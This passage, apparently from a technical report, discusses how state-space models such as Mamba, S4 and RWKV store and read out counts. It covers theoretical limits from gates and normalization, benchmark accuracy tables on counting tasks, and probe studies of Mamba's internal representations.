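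An SSM can therefore store a count as an LSTM does, but the count is harder to read out. Sarrof and colleagues show this with strings of $N$ ones, where the network must classify $N$ as odd or even. If the gate is below 1, the state levels off as the string gets longer. If the gate is exactly 1, the state can keep growing, but normalization leaves only its direction, which hardly changes for large $N$. The layer's output converges in both cases, so at limited precision the network eventually can't distinguish odd from even. This supports the resolution argument, because a count that grows along a line becomes unreadable once normalization removes its magnitude.

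The network could solve this particular task by multiplying its state by −1 at each 1, which would switch the state between two values. (The printed construction sets the gate for a 0 to 0, which would erase the state. That gate has to be 1.) But none of the SSMs with input-dependent gates that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed, including Mamba, allow negative gates. Multiplying by −1 rotates the state by half a turn, and counting modulo 10 would need a tenth of a turn for each item. Gates that are never negative can make the state grow, shrink or stay the same, but they can't rotate it.

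Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, find that SSMs with a fixed number of bits per value can recognize only regular languages, the class that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Unlimited counting is outside that class, so an SSM on real hardware can count only up to some maximum. For example, an accumulator that adds ones in bfloat16 stops at 256, although higher precision makes the limit much higher.

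*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) shows that SSMs share many of the theoretical limits of transformers despite their recurrent form. Its main example is tracking a series of rearrangements, so the result doesn't rule out plain counting.

### How well state-space models learn to count

Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on nine counter languages with strings of up to 50 characters. The model was perfect on new strings of up to 50 characters, but on strings of 51 to 100 characters it did worse than the transformers in an earlier study. LSTMs were perfect in both length ranges.

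Mamba did much better when the count was bounded. When the researchers repeated Yao and colleagues' experiment, in which the bracket depth never exceeds 10, a two-layer Mamba was almost perfect even on strings longer than any in training. In both experiments, the longest test strings were twice as long as the longest training strings, so the main obstacle seems to be larger counts rather than longer strings. This fits Sarrof and colleagues' explanation that their construction for counter languages needs values that grow without limit. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks and languages also differ between the two experiments.

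Chang and Bisk tested more kinds of counting. In the first task in the table below, each sequence starts with a number and the network counts on from there, so it learns number words up to 100 without seeing more than 50 items in any training sequence. In the second, the count restarts after every ten items. In the third, the network keeps separate counts for up to ten kinds of token, none of which occurs more than ten times. S4 is an early SSM whose gates are the same for every token, and RWKV-v6 is a related design with a fading memory of earlier tokens. The table shows accuracy at positions 51 to 100, after training on sequences of 50 items.

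| Task and layers | LSTM | Simple RNN | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing count, 1 layer | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 7.8% | 29.4% |
| Continuing count, 4 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Count modulo 10, 1 layer | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Count modulo 10, 4 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| Separate counts, 1 layer | 100% | 94.5% | 59.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
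| Separate counts, 4 layers | 100% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 97.0% | 100% |

These are the best results from five runs, each measured at its best point in training. Results for Mamba and RWKV varied widely between runs, so a typical network would do worse.

Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer designs do worse because their updates are linear, but that can't be the whole explanation, since S4 also has linear updates and does nearly as well as the LSTM on the first two tasks. Differences in the gates better explain the results on the second task, counting modulo 10, and the third, counting ten kinds of token separately. S4's gates can be complex numbers, so it can rotate its state by 36 degrees at each token and return to the start after ten. This works when all the tokens are alike, but S4 can't adjust the rotation to the token, which makes it harder to count ten kinds separately. Mamba and RWKV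 can adjust their gates to the token but can't rotate their states, which would explain why they do well on separate counts and fail at counting modulo 10.

A task that combines both demands, keeping separate counts modulo 4, gives further support. S4 reached at most 37.8%, Mamba 60.7% and RWKV 83.1%, while LSTMs and simple RNNs were perfect. An LSTM or simple RNN can change its state in a way that depends on both the token and the current state, so it isn't limited to either kind of update.

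A one-layer Mamba got only 7.8% on the continuing count. Its gates don't explain this, because an accumulator doesn't need to turn. The model was perfect on the counts it had trained on, so it had either learned a method that works only in that range or couldn't read larger values. Adding layers solved most of the problem, and the four-layer Mamba scored only slightly below a four-layer transformer with rotary positional encodings, which reached 98.9%. The same-layer link lets a model carry a count, but training doesn't always produce a counter that works beyond the training range.

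### What Mamba represents internally

Accuracy doesn't show how Mamba stores a count, and researchers know much less about its internals than about a transformer's. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet systematically applied circuit-level analysis to state space models such as Mamba.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small Mamba models and transformers that processed Dyck-2 strings. In the first of four layers, probe accuracy averaged 81.1% for Mamba, 82.9% for its successor Mamba-2 and 99.3% for the transformer. From the second layer on, it was at least 99.9% in all three. The early Mamba layers also spread the information over more dimensions than the later ones did. The designs already showed the same difference at the first checkpoint, after 195 training steps.

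An accumulator in Mamba's first layer could in principle hold the exact bracket depth in a single dimension. If the same-layer link were enough to produce such a counter, that layer should have been one of the easiest places to read the brackets' state. The probe results are some evidence that the link isn't enough, although Dyck-2 also requires the network to remember bracket types, which may account for part of the extra dimensions. Although the transformer's first layer held readable information, Mamba generalized better and was about 15 percentage points more accurate on strings of length 120.

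Mamba's state may also be hard to read directly even when it holds the right information. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied models that had to memorize pairs of tokens and return the second when given the first. Their compressed states showed no clear pattern until the researchers projected them back onto the vocabulary, which revealed the stored pairs. The task involves no counting, but a count could be hidden in a similar way, so failing to find a counter in single units would be weak evidence that the model has none.

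The results from SSMs suggest that recurrence alone doesn't explain the difference. The LSTMs with the clearest one-dimensional counters can carry a value forward, but they also leave that value unnormalized and need only a simple threshold to use it. Mamba can also carry a value forward, but it normalizes its output and has more trouble with growing counts. That fits the resolution argument, though Mamba also differs from an LSTM in its linear updates. The comparison argument has less support in models other than Claude, because none of these SSM experiments requires a network to match one varying count against another inside an attention score.
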